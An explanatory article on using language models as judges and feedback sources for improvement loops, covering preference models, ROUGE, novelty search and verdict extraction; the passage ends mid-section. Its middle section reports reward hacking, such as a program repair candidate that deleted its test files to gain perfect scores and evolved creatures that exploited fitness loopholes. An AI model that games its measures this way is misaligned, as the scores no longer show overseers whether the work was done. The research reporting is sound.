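# Using language models instead of human-written fitness functions to judge and improve outputs

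## What an improvement signal is

An improvement signal is information about which of a system's outputs are better, or what to change in them. Every method that improves something by trial and error needs one. People have usually supplied it as a formula or a large set of human ratings. Large language models can now supply it too, by reading an output and returning a score, a choice between two versions or a written criticism. This makes it possible to automatically improve qualities that nobody has managed to put in a formula, such as the clarity of an explanation, though the improvement is limited by the quality of the model's judgement.

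### The loop

All these methods run the same loop. A system produces one or more candidates, an evaluator assesses them, and the system keeps the better ones or revises them based on the assessment. The loop then repeats with the resulting candidates. An evaluator is anything that applies a standard to an output, such as a person, a program, a model trained for the purpose, or a general-purpose model with written instructions.

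*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a simple version, using a drawing of a unicorn as its running example. The drawing is written in SVG, a text format for describing shapes. A language model writes the first attempt from the request alone. In each later round, it receives the best drawing so far and all the comments collected, and writes a new version. An evaluating model that can read images compares the two drawings, picks the better one and explains its choice in comments such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". If the new drawing wins, it replaces the previous best. Otherwise, the system discards the drawing but keeps the comments. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

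Other versions differ mostly in what they keep. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies, and discards the copies that score worst. Training changes the model that produces the candidates, so its next outputs start out better. The unicorn loop leaves the model unchanged and keeps only the improved unicorn.

These loops have no notion of "better" apart from their evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. The survey traces every failure it catalogues in self-evaluating systems to this dependence on an evaluator.

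### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its output depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. The input text is called the *prompt* and the output text is called the *completion*. A prompt can contain a short story and a request to mark it out of ten, which is enough to make the model an evaluator but doesn't guarantee that its marks are any good.

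*Fine-tuning* continues training a model after this first training, using a smaller, chosen set of data. In the simplest kind, the model learns to imitate good completions token by token, so someone must already have those completions.

*Reinforcement learning* doesn't need them. The system tries something, receives a number for it (the *reward*), and shifts towards whatever earned more. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains this with a thermostat that measures the room temperature and can turn a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, although nobody programmed that rule. When researchers train a language model this way, the prompt corresponds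 to the room temperature and the completion to the heater switch. A single reward usually covers the whole completion, however long.

The reward is one of several kinds of number that can guide an improvement loop. A *fitness function* is a rule, usually a formula or a program, that scores each candidate so that a search can select among them. For a wing, it might be lift divided by drag. In classical reinforcement learning, the reward is also a fixed rule, and it is considered part of the environment in which the system learns. A *benchmark metric* scores a system on a fixed set of test tasks, such as by the percentage of maths problems it gets right or the number of words its translations share with a human translator's. It is usually used to measure finished systems, but a loop can also select by it, and the score may then rise without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

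A *preference model* differs from all of these in that nobody writes the rule. People compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns from their choices to give any single output a score. Lambert sets out the usual method, which goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each output *i* has a hidden score *r*ᵢ, and the chance that someone prefers *i* to *j* depends only on the gap between the two scores:

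P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model so that these predictions fit the choices people made. For each recorded pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output the person chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored that output two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below.

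Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scores of other outputs. Once the model exists, it can score outputs that no person has looked at, and an improvement loop can use those scores as fitness values or rewards.

### A number, a comparison or a remark

A signal can be a number for one output, a comparison of two outputs, or text describing what to change. Only the first two have simple definitions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a function from an output to a value, such as a whole number from 1 to 10, and a comparison as a judgement that one output is better than, worse than or equal to another.

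*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on machine-written text, shows with an example how much improvement signals differ. A passage says that artificial intelligence could revolutionise industries but that ethical concerns need handling, and a system summarises it as "AI can change industries."

The signal can be numerical. In the survey's example, the summary scores 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance. From these scores, the improver (the program or model that writes the next version) can determine that the wording is fine and the content falls short, but not what the content lacks. With a single overall score, it could not even determine whether to work on the wording or the content.

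Now suppose the evaluator prefers a second summary, "AI could transform industries but raises ethical concerns". The improver can keep the preferred summary, but the comparison doesn't show whether that summary is good, or whether the evaluator preferred it for the added clause or just for the livelier verb. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the strength of a preference and the reasons behind it among the things that comparisons leave out.

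The textual feedback in the example, "Misses the ethical concerns," shows what the improver should add, and no second summary is needed.

Lee and colleagues point out that a comparison of two outputs conveys at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Allowing ties raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A score out of ten can convey at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a sentence can convey much more. The content is probably more important than the amount, though, because many different faults could lead to a score of seven, and a written comment can identify the one that did.

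However, feedback in words does not always contain more information than a number. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes several kinds of critique that a model might receive on a wrong answer to a maths problem. The simplest is the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect", which gives the same information as a score of zero. A fuller version adds that the correct answer is 7/25, but does not show where the mistake is. The most detailed kind goes through the working step by step and can identify the line with the mistake, but a model writes this critique and can pick the wrong line.

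People still use numbers and comparisons mainly because they are easy for a machine to use. A program can sort numbers, average them and feed them into the formulas that adjust a model's weights. A comment such as "Misses the ethical concerns" is useless until a person or model reads it and turns it into an edit. Comparisons have another advantage when people supply the signal, because rankings tend to be easier to collect than ratings. According to *Bridging the Gap*, a request for a single number is often ill-defined, so ratings vary from one person to the next and may fail to separate outputs of similar quality.

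Remarks are also less dependable than they look. Lee and colleagues call textual feedback approximate and sometimes contradictory, so in their unicorn loop the remarks shape the next drawing, but a comparison decides whether to keep it. A bad remark wastes a round, but it cannot by itself replace the best drawing with a worse one.

### Who sets the standard, who applies it and who checks

"The model judged the outputs" can mean that the model wrote the criteria, applied them, or checked how well they were applied. In a school essay exam, an examination board writes the marking scheme, teachers use it to mark the essays, and a moderator re-marks a sample to check the teachers' marking. Each job can go wrong separately. The scheme may be bad even if teachers follow it faithfully. Teachers may also apply a good scheme carelessly, and the moderator who catches this may have no say over the scheme.

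Improvement loops divide up in the same way. Someone writes the *criterion*, which states what counts as better, an evaluator applies it to each output, and ideally someone checks that the evaluator applied it well. In the unicorn experiments, the researchers wrote five sets of instructions as criteria, each favouring a different style, such as ink wash or stained glass. The language model GPT-5-mini applied them. As a check, the researchers had it judge each pair of pictures twice with the order swapped, and accepted a winner only if the two verdicts agreed. If the verdicts still disagreed after three attempts, they discarded the comparison. This check catches a model that favours whichever picture comes first, but not one with a consistently mistaken idea of what stained glass looks like. Someone who knows stained glass would have to look at the pictures to catch that.

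A preference model's criterion is harder to find. The model learns from choices made by people paid to compare outputs, not from the long written instructions those people usually receive. Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow their own values, the model applies a criterion that nobody wrote down.

How much checking an evaluator needs depends on what kind it is. A *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a test suite, checks correctness by a procedure. A *judge* is a language model used as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues classify evaluators slightly differently, by whether they guarantee soundness. A proof checker does, so its verdicts don't need individual review, though someone should confirm that it checked the intended theorem. A test suite is weaker because a program can pass every test and still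 contain errors, and a judge offers no guarantee.

The same survey sorts improvement loops by who validates the improvement. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, the signal comes automatically, and people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that this classification takes the objective as given and does not cover whether the criterion is still the right one. A loop can therefore count as closed even if it relies entirely on a criterion that a person wrote into a prompt. The later sections describe whether a person or the model writes the criterion, applies it, and checks the result.

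### A string and a story

For some tasks, the criterion is so simple that hardly any of this matters. Suppose a program has to turn a random string of six letters into the word CANDLE. A string's fitness is the number of positions where its letter matches the target's. Each round, the program makes a few copies of the current string, changes one random letter in each, and keeps the fittest string among the copies and the original.

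| Round | Candidates, with matching letters | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | XAQDMT (2) | XAQDMT |
| 1 | XJQDMT (1), XAQBMT (1), XAQDLT (3) | XAQDLT |
| 2 | RAQDLT (3), XANDLT (4), XAQDLP (3) | XANDLT |
| 3 | XANKLT (3), XANDLE (5), XAVDLT (3) | XANDLE |

One letter is still wrong. Real rounds would usually make less progress than these, because most random changes achieve nothing. If *k* letters are wrong, a change that picks both the position and the new letter at random has a *k*/6 × 1/26 chance of correcting one. Getting from XAQDMT to CANDLE takes about 156 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 325 altered copies on average. Typing six random letters at a time until CANDLE comes up would take about 309 million attempts.

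The fitness function makes that difference because it gives partial credit. If it gave 1 to CANDLE and 0 to everything else, XANDLE would score no better than XAQDMT, and the program would have no basis for selecting one over the other.

The task is artificial because anyone who can write this fitness function already has the answer. A useful fitness function scores candidates when nobody knows the best one in advance. For example, a wing design can be scored by its lift divided by its drag. But a program still has to be able to calculate the score.

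A short story has no target text to match. In one draft, a woman returns to clear out her late father's house, and the story is decent until the last page, which is flat. A program could count the draft's spelling mistakes or the words it shares with a Chekhov story, but neither count measures how good the draft is, and a copy of the Chekhov story would get full marks on the second. The program also can't score the draft piece by piece, as it does with the letters of CANDLE, because cutting a sentence from the first page might tighten the story or ruin an ending that depends on it.

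Many readers who could not have written a story can still say which of two drafts is better and roughly where the worse one loses them. Lee and colleagues designed their loop for outputs that, like stories, are easier to judge than to produce. Chen and colleagues include creative writing among the tasks that have no checkable signal.

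## Why hand-written fitness functions held earlier methods back

Until about 2022, most automatic improvement relied on a score that somebody had defined before the search began. This caused four problems. Some qualities have no good formula. A formula can describe the goal correctly and still leave a search stuck. A search can raise the score without achieving the goal. The definition of the score also stays fixed, even if the search finds something more worthwhile than the original goal. Researchers found ways around these problems, but most of these methods took a lot of human time or needed new data for every task.

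### Summaries that scored better and read worse

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so researchers have often used ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Suppose the human summary is "the bridge closed on Monday". The jumble "on bridge the Monday closed" gets 100% on ROUGE-1, 0% on ROUGE-2 and 40% on ROUGE-L. A sensible paraphrase, such as "traffic cannot cross the river this week", shares only the word "the" and scores badly on all three.

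Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a system on ROUGE directly. Their data were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with human-written summaries, including about 287,000 pairs for training. One model learned only to predict the human summaries word by word. The researchers then continued training from that model with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by always taking the likeliest next word, and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training minimised this quantity:

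loss = (*r*(likeliest summary) − *r*(random summary)) × log P(random summary)

Here *r* is the ROUGE-L score and P is the probability the model gives to the random summary. If the random summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, and training lowers the loss by making that summary more probable; if it scores lower, training makes it less probable. Readability affects the result only if it affects ROUGE-L.

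A third model was trained on both objectives at once. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

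The model trained only on ROUGE-L got the highest ROUGE scores and by far the worst readability. The most common fault in its summaries was a string of short, cut-off sentences near the end, such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races" in its summary of a Formula 1 article. That summary still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

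Training on ROUGE still helped somewhat when combined with imitation of human text. The model trained on both objectives beat the imitation-only model in every column of the table. Imitation kept the sentences readable without requiring anyone to define readability.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later used these human ratings to compare automatic measures. A score from a language model tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but tracked relevance worse. This makes sense, because a fluent summary can leave out the article's main point. Measures that used a question-answering program tracked both qualities better than ROUGE did. Better formulas than ROUGE were therefore possible, but the improvement came from using trained language models in them.

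### A maze where heading for the goal fails

ROUGE fails because it measures word overlap, which isn't the quality people want. A measure can also describe the goal perfectly and still be a bad guide to reaching it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) demonstrates this with a simulated robot that has a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. A small neural network steers the robot using six distance sensors and four sensors that indicate the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm starts with simple networks, alters them and gradually adds connections.

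The obvious fitness function for a robot in the maze is a constant minus its final distance from the goal. This defines success correctly, since a robot that reaches the goal scores highest. However, the maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot stuck in one may score higher than a robot that has completed the first part of the real route but is farther from the goal. Selection then favours the stuck robot. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem *deceptive* and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can get them out.

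Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the goal. It scores each robot *x* by how far its final position is from the *k* nearest final positions of other robots:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), summed over the *k* nearest positions μ₁ to μₖ

These positions come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time. Once many robots have ended up in the same dead end, another robot that stops there scores close to zero. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor scores well even if it is farther from the goal. The search spreads through the maze this way until a robot reaches the goal.

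Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with each score. As a control, they also ran it with random scores on the first two mazes.

| Maze | Distance to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

On the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Even on the medium maze, selecting for closeness took an average of 56,334 trials to find a solution, compared with 18,274 for novelty search.

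The last row shows a weakness of novelty search. Without the outer walls, a robot can always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, where it learns nothing useful about the maze. Novelty search also needs a person to decide what counts as different behaviour. Final position worked well here, but when Lehman and Stanley treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

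Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, so these counts can't show how common deception is in practice. Some researchers argued that the field overemphasised deception, while another concluded that every challenging problem involves some of it. But Lehman and Stanley also found evidence in a less contrived task, evolving controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. The controllers from novelty search walked significantly farther than those selected for walking.

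*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that an objective provides less informative guidance as it becomes more ambitious. One common remedy is to set easier intermediate goals. This helps if someone already knows what the intermediate steps are, but for an ambitious goal, those steps may be the main unknown.

### Falling creatures and deleted files

Sometimes a search reaches a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had worked with evolutionary algorithms, many of them about this problem.

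In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to evolve ways of moving over land, so he defined fitness as their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of crawling or walking. Some added a somersault to go farther. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to fall before he began measuring its speed.

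The falling creatures did move fast, so the measurement was accurate. In the second case, the search broke the measuring process. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment, its fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and without them the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the others.

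People now call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to track. People usually respond by patching the measure, but the new version can have a loophole too. Krcah, whose work followed on from Sims's, tried to evolve creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that didn't move. He then scored creatures by how high their lowest block rose from the ground. This time, some scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. They grew a heavy head on a long pole and toppled over head first, which swung the bottom of the pole into the air.

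The people writing the function don't close these loopholes in advance, mostly because they don't think of them. Another anecdote describes a search for the arrangement of rock layers that would explain the echoes from underground explosions. The best candidates scored very highly on a standard fitness function in geology, but an expert who looked at them immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. He could judge a picture using knowledge that nobody had thought to write into the function.

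The collection doesn't show how often such failures happen, because its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose among 90 submissions. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers intended to select and what they selected. Such a gap needn't ruin a project. GenProg often repairs programs successfully, and after Sims fixed several loopholes, his creatures evolved many legitimate ways of moving. But in each case a person had to look at the outputs to notice the problem, because the scores looked excellent.

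### When a better goal turns up

Even a fitness function that has no loopholes and guides the search well may measure something that turns out to matter less than another discovery. For example, a search for wings with high lift and low drag might produce one that is unusually quiet. An engineer might decide to pursue quiet wings instead, but the program would discard this one as soon as another had slightly better lift for its drag, because its fitness function has no term for noise. Nobody could have added that term beforehand without knowing that noise would matter.

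The closest experimental evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the variants they like and continuing from one another's results. Kenneth Stanley and Brian Woolley took pictures that visitors had bred and set them as fixed targets for an evolutionary algorithm. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that recounts the experiment, the algorithm could not reproduce the pictures with the same sophistication. Stanley and Woolley concluded that an objective leads a search away from more interesting results.

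One explanation is that visitors reached these pictures by changing their minds about what they were making. However, deception, as in the maze, would also explain the result, since an early ancestor of a picture may look nothing like it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a distant target is a poor guide than that changing goals helps.

A fixed goal is often what people want anyway. If a bridge must carry a certain load, nobody wants the search to become interested in something else. The limitation matters more in open-ended work such as art or research, where deciding what is worth pursuing is part of the task. (Some later systems ask language models whether a discovery is interesting, as the section on searching for good and varied work describes.)

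### What the workarounds cost

The most direct alternative to a formula is to have a person judge the results. In *interactive evolution*, the program repeatedly shows someone a set of candidates, the person chooses the best ones, and the program makes variants of those. This can work even when nobody can define the quality they want. The person can also reject a creature that falls when it was supposed to walk, or change the goal after seeing something better.

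But people are slow and get tired. Successful runs of novelty search on the hard maze took an average of 35,109 trials. If someone spent five seconds judging each one, a single run would take 49 hours, and their standards would probably drift long before the end. Interactive evolution therefore has to use small populations and few generations. Picbreeder makes longer runs possible by spreading the work over many visitors, but different visitors may select for different things.

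A *surrogate model* can reduce the number of slow evaluations. If simulating a wing takes an hour, researchers can simulate a few hundred wings and train a fast model to predict the results for others. The search then uses these predictions and runs the real simulation only on promising candidates. The same approach can predict a person's choices in interactive evolution.

The surrogate needs training examples from the task it will be used on, so one trained to predict drag can't judge summaries. A successful search also tends to produce designs unlike the training examples, and the surrogate's predictions are less reliable for those designs. Above all, the surrogate inherits the faults of whatever it predicts. Paulus and colleagues got unreadable summaries when they optimized for ROUGE, and replacing ROUGE with a perfect predictor of it would have saved time without making the summaries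 more readable.

Preference models come closer to measuring qualities that have no formula, because they learn from people's choices between outputs. Summarisation was one of the early successes. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries to train a system, and people generally preferred its summaries to the human-written references.

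At two minutes per comparison, 65,000 comparisons would take one person more than a year of full-time work. That may be worthwhile for a widely used system, but it makes little sense for someone who wants to improve a few hundred poems or compare two styles of teaching. The preference model also keeps the preferences it learned. If its owners decide that summaries should be shorter or should always mention uncertainty, they may have to collect new comparisons. They could start by changing a sentence in the prompt if they used a model that follows written instructions.

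### Self-improvement towards a supplied target

None of this required the improving system to be simple. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, and it too starts from a target that people supply. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the program begins with an ordinary problem solver and a component that searches for mathematical proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

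*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it immediately would give higher utility than keeping the current program. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code can replace the problem solver or even the proof searcher itself. The comparison includes the option to keep searching for a better rewrite, so Schmidhuber can prove that each accepted change is the best available given the axioms and the machine's resources.

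"Best" here means best according to *u*. In *2006* (2007), his history of AI research, Schmidhuber calls the goal an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine could use a formula for "expected future reward" in a maze or a factory, but for short stories somebody would first have to write axioms specifying which ones earn reward. The machine can't independently discover that those axioms describe the wrong stories, because it evaluates every rewrite with its existing utility function. It must also ignore any improvement it can't prove is an improvement.

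*Automated architecture search* shows the same dependence. Each candidate is a neural network design, which specifies details such as the number and type of layers and how they connect. The program trains each design, tests it on examples not used in training, and uses the accuracy as its fitness. People choose the task and usually label the examples. A search for a better image classifier can change almost everything about the network, but it has no way to detect that the photographs are labeled wrongly.

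The method works well within those bounds. In 2018, Google researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find an image classifier, AmoebaNet, that outperformed the best human designs on the standard ImageNet benchmark. Correct labels are easy to count, their number closely reflects what the researchers wanted, and a slightly better design usually gets a slightly better score. AmoebaNet's success is strong evidence that evolution and learning were not what held earlier methods back.

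Board games are even better suited to automatic scoring, because the rules define a win. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with game results as its reward, and beat a leading program at each. Nobody had to define an elegant move or a promising position. Self-play also reduces the problem of a distant goal, because a program facing an opponent of similar strength wins some games and loses others from the start.

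There are exceptions even in games. Lehman and Stanley note that populations evolving against each other may settle on mediocre strategies or cycle among the same few. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, one evolved program won many games of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board by choosing squares extremely far away. According to Lehman and colleagues, the opposing programs tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. Winning was the right measure of play, but the competition also counted an opponent's crash as a win.

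### A language model that only made the variations

Language models were first used in this kind of search to generate candidates. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) addressed a different weakness of evolutionary algorithms, which is that random changes to a program almost always break it. They replaced the random changes with edits written by a language model trained on changes programmers made to real code. The model reads a program and a short description, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and writes a plausible edit.

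To test this, the researchers put up to five errors into a short program and counted how often a single edit fixed all of them. With five errors, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the language model sometimes succeeded because it could make several related corrections at once.

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs move across terrain. Each candidate was a Python program that built a robot. Its fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass travelled along flat ground in a fixed time. The search divided robots by height, width and mass into 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells, and kept the best robot found for each cell. This is a form of quality-diversity search. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) points out that such searches typically need hand-designed measures of both quality and diversity.

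The researchers wrote four simple starting programs and ran the search three times from each, testing 1,024,000 edits per run. Most starting programs filled nearly all the cells with robots. Training the language model further on the edits that the search had accepted made later runs considerably better. From those later runs, the researchers collected about 280,000 programs whose robots travelled at least half as far as the best robot in the same cell, even though the original model had seen no Sodarace programs.

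They then used these programs to train models that design robots, and applied reinforcement learning to adapt the designs to particular terrains, such as a tunnel or bumpy ground. The reward was again distance travelled. Training was sometimes unstable, but the resulting models produced different robots for different terrains. In most cases, these were as good as or better than the best of 1,024 robots sampled from the earlier data or models, though sometimes only slightly better.

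Even with a better source of variations, researchers still had to check what the score was rewarding. One starting program, which arranged masses in a circle, led to some of the highest scores for quality and diversity. But the researchers found that many of its robots moved chaotically, in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground. Preliminary experiments suggested that such robots harmed the later training, so the researchers left those runs out.

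An earlier run from the same starting program had produced a working wheel. Later experiments showed that wheels were particularly good at crossing bumpy ground, but the search runs used for the final results never produced one. The fitness function had scored the wheel only by how far it rolled on flat ground, so it got no more credit than any other robot that travelled as far.

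## How a language model's judgement becomes a score

Someone who wants a search to favour stories with satisfying endings can put that criterion in a prompt and have a language model apply it. But the model produces text, and a search or training method needs a number or a winner. There are several ways to turn the text into either.

### Ways to extract a verdict

The simplest is a yes-or-no question. Take the story about the woman clearing out her late father's house, whose last page was flat. The prompt contains the story and asks, "Does the ending follow from what came before?" Suppose that, for the first token of its reply, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36 and "No" 0.54, while other tokens, such as "The", share the remaining 0.10. The score is the share of "Yes" within the two answers that count:

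score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40

If the model judges a revised draft and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.57 and "No" a probability of 0.38, the draft scores 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.60. The score reflects the model's uncertainty, which a written answer would hide. Two drafts might both get a "Yes" but score 0.55 and 0.95, so a search could still choose between them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used this formula to score whether an answer contains flaws, so a high score was bad. They fine-tuned their models on human yes-or-no labels, but the formula works with any model whose token probabilities are available. For some commercial models they aren't, but users can ask the same question several times and count the answers instead.

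A judge can also give a rating, say from 1 to 10. Ratings make it easy to sort many candidates, but they tend to bunch together. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated ten models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part prompts for chat assistants. The average rating was 9.58, which leaves little room to separate good answers from very good ones. Scores also differed by about two points depending on the judge, so a 9 from one judge may not mean the same as a 9 from another.

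Comparisons avoid the bunching. The prompt labels two outputs A and B and asks which is better, and the formula above turns the probabilities of "A" and "B" into a score. As in the unicorn experiments, the usual precaution is to ask twice with the outputs swapped, in case the judge favours one position. Suppose the judge compares the endings of the two drafts:

| Draft shown first | P(first is better) | P(second is better) | Probability for the revised draft |
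| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Revised | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The draft shown first wins both times, so the winner depends on the order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a *position flip*. A system that asked only once, with the original first, would have rejected the revision. A strict rule treats the flip as a tie and keeps the original. Averaging the revision's two probabilities gives (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65, so the system keeps the revision. Averaging uses more of the information, since the judge favoured the revision strongly in one order and the original only weakly in the other, but this helps only if the size of the probabilities is meaningful.

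A *rubric* replaces the overall question with a list of requirements. For the story, three points might depend on whether the ending follows from earlier events, two on whether the reader learns something about the father, and one on whether the dialogue sounds natural. The judge marks each item separately and a program adds up the points. A draft that fails only on the ending gets 3 out of 6, and the separate marks show which requirement it failed. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, compared a judge's marks with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.20 without a rubric and 0.62 with one, although the judge still marked the models' work more generously than the experts did.

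The judge can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This can improve the verdict, but it makes the probabilities less informative. Once the written reasoning favours A, the judge is almost certain to answer "A", so the probability no longer reflects how close the case was. One remedy is to generate several separate pieces of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities. If four of them lead to a probability of 0.98 for A and the fifth leads to 0.03, the average is 0.79. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, averaged five samples this way and found a small improvement over using one.

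Reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), judges had to work out which of two conversations was between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.9% right at its maximum reasoning setting and 77.6% with no reasoning.

### Why a next-word predictor can judge

The usual explanation for why a language model can judge outputs is that its training text is full of judgements, such as book reviews, corrected homework, code reviews, and arguments about whether a proof works. To predict how a review continues after it quotes a clumsy passage, a model has to learn what reviewers complain about. When someone then prompts the model for a verdict, a verdict is the natural continuation of the text.

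If this is right, a model should have some ability to judge before anyone trains it on ratings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models of 0.8 to 52 billion weights, most of which had learned only to predict text. Each model answered questions in trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming. It then had to label one of its own answers "True" or "False". The researchers called the probability it assigned to "True" P(True).

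Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Larger models were better at assessing their own answers in almost every test. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were also reasonably well *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 0.7 were right. Without examples, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for most answers and was poorly calibrated. The examples helped the model express its confidence more than they helped it separate right answers from wrong ones.

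Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking it to judge one of them also helped. The improvement was significant for short answers but smaller for programs and worked maths problems. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. A model's own mistakes are presumably harder for it to detect because it gave them a high enough probability to write them.

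Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it could. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer, although the training had used only questions without supporting text.

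The model's ability to predict which questions it could answer transferred unevenly to new tasks. The researchers measured this ability by the chance that a question the model could answer got a higher prediction than one it couldn't, so random predictions would score 0.5. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.86 on other trivia questions but 0.61 when the task was to predict the last word of a passage.

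These experiments support part of the explanation. Learning to predict text is enough to produce some ability to judge, and larger models have more of it. But the experiments don't show that this ability comes from reviews and corrections, which would require training a model on text with those removed. The ability also depended on the format of the question. Even the largest model did much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question.

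Later training can distort the probabilities too. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were badly overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to one. For a two-way choice, this turns a confidence of 95% into 76%.

### A test on 438 comparisons

Bai and colleagues, who like Kadavath worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model's verdicts could replace human labels in training. They first tested whether models could choose the better of two replies in a conversation. Each pair tested some aspect of being helpful, honest and harmless. Models already chose correctly on well over 90% of the 221 pairs from earlier work, so the researchers wrote another 217, many of which tested subtler kinds of harm. In some, an evasive reply was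 worse than one that was harmless and useful.

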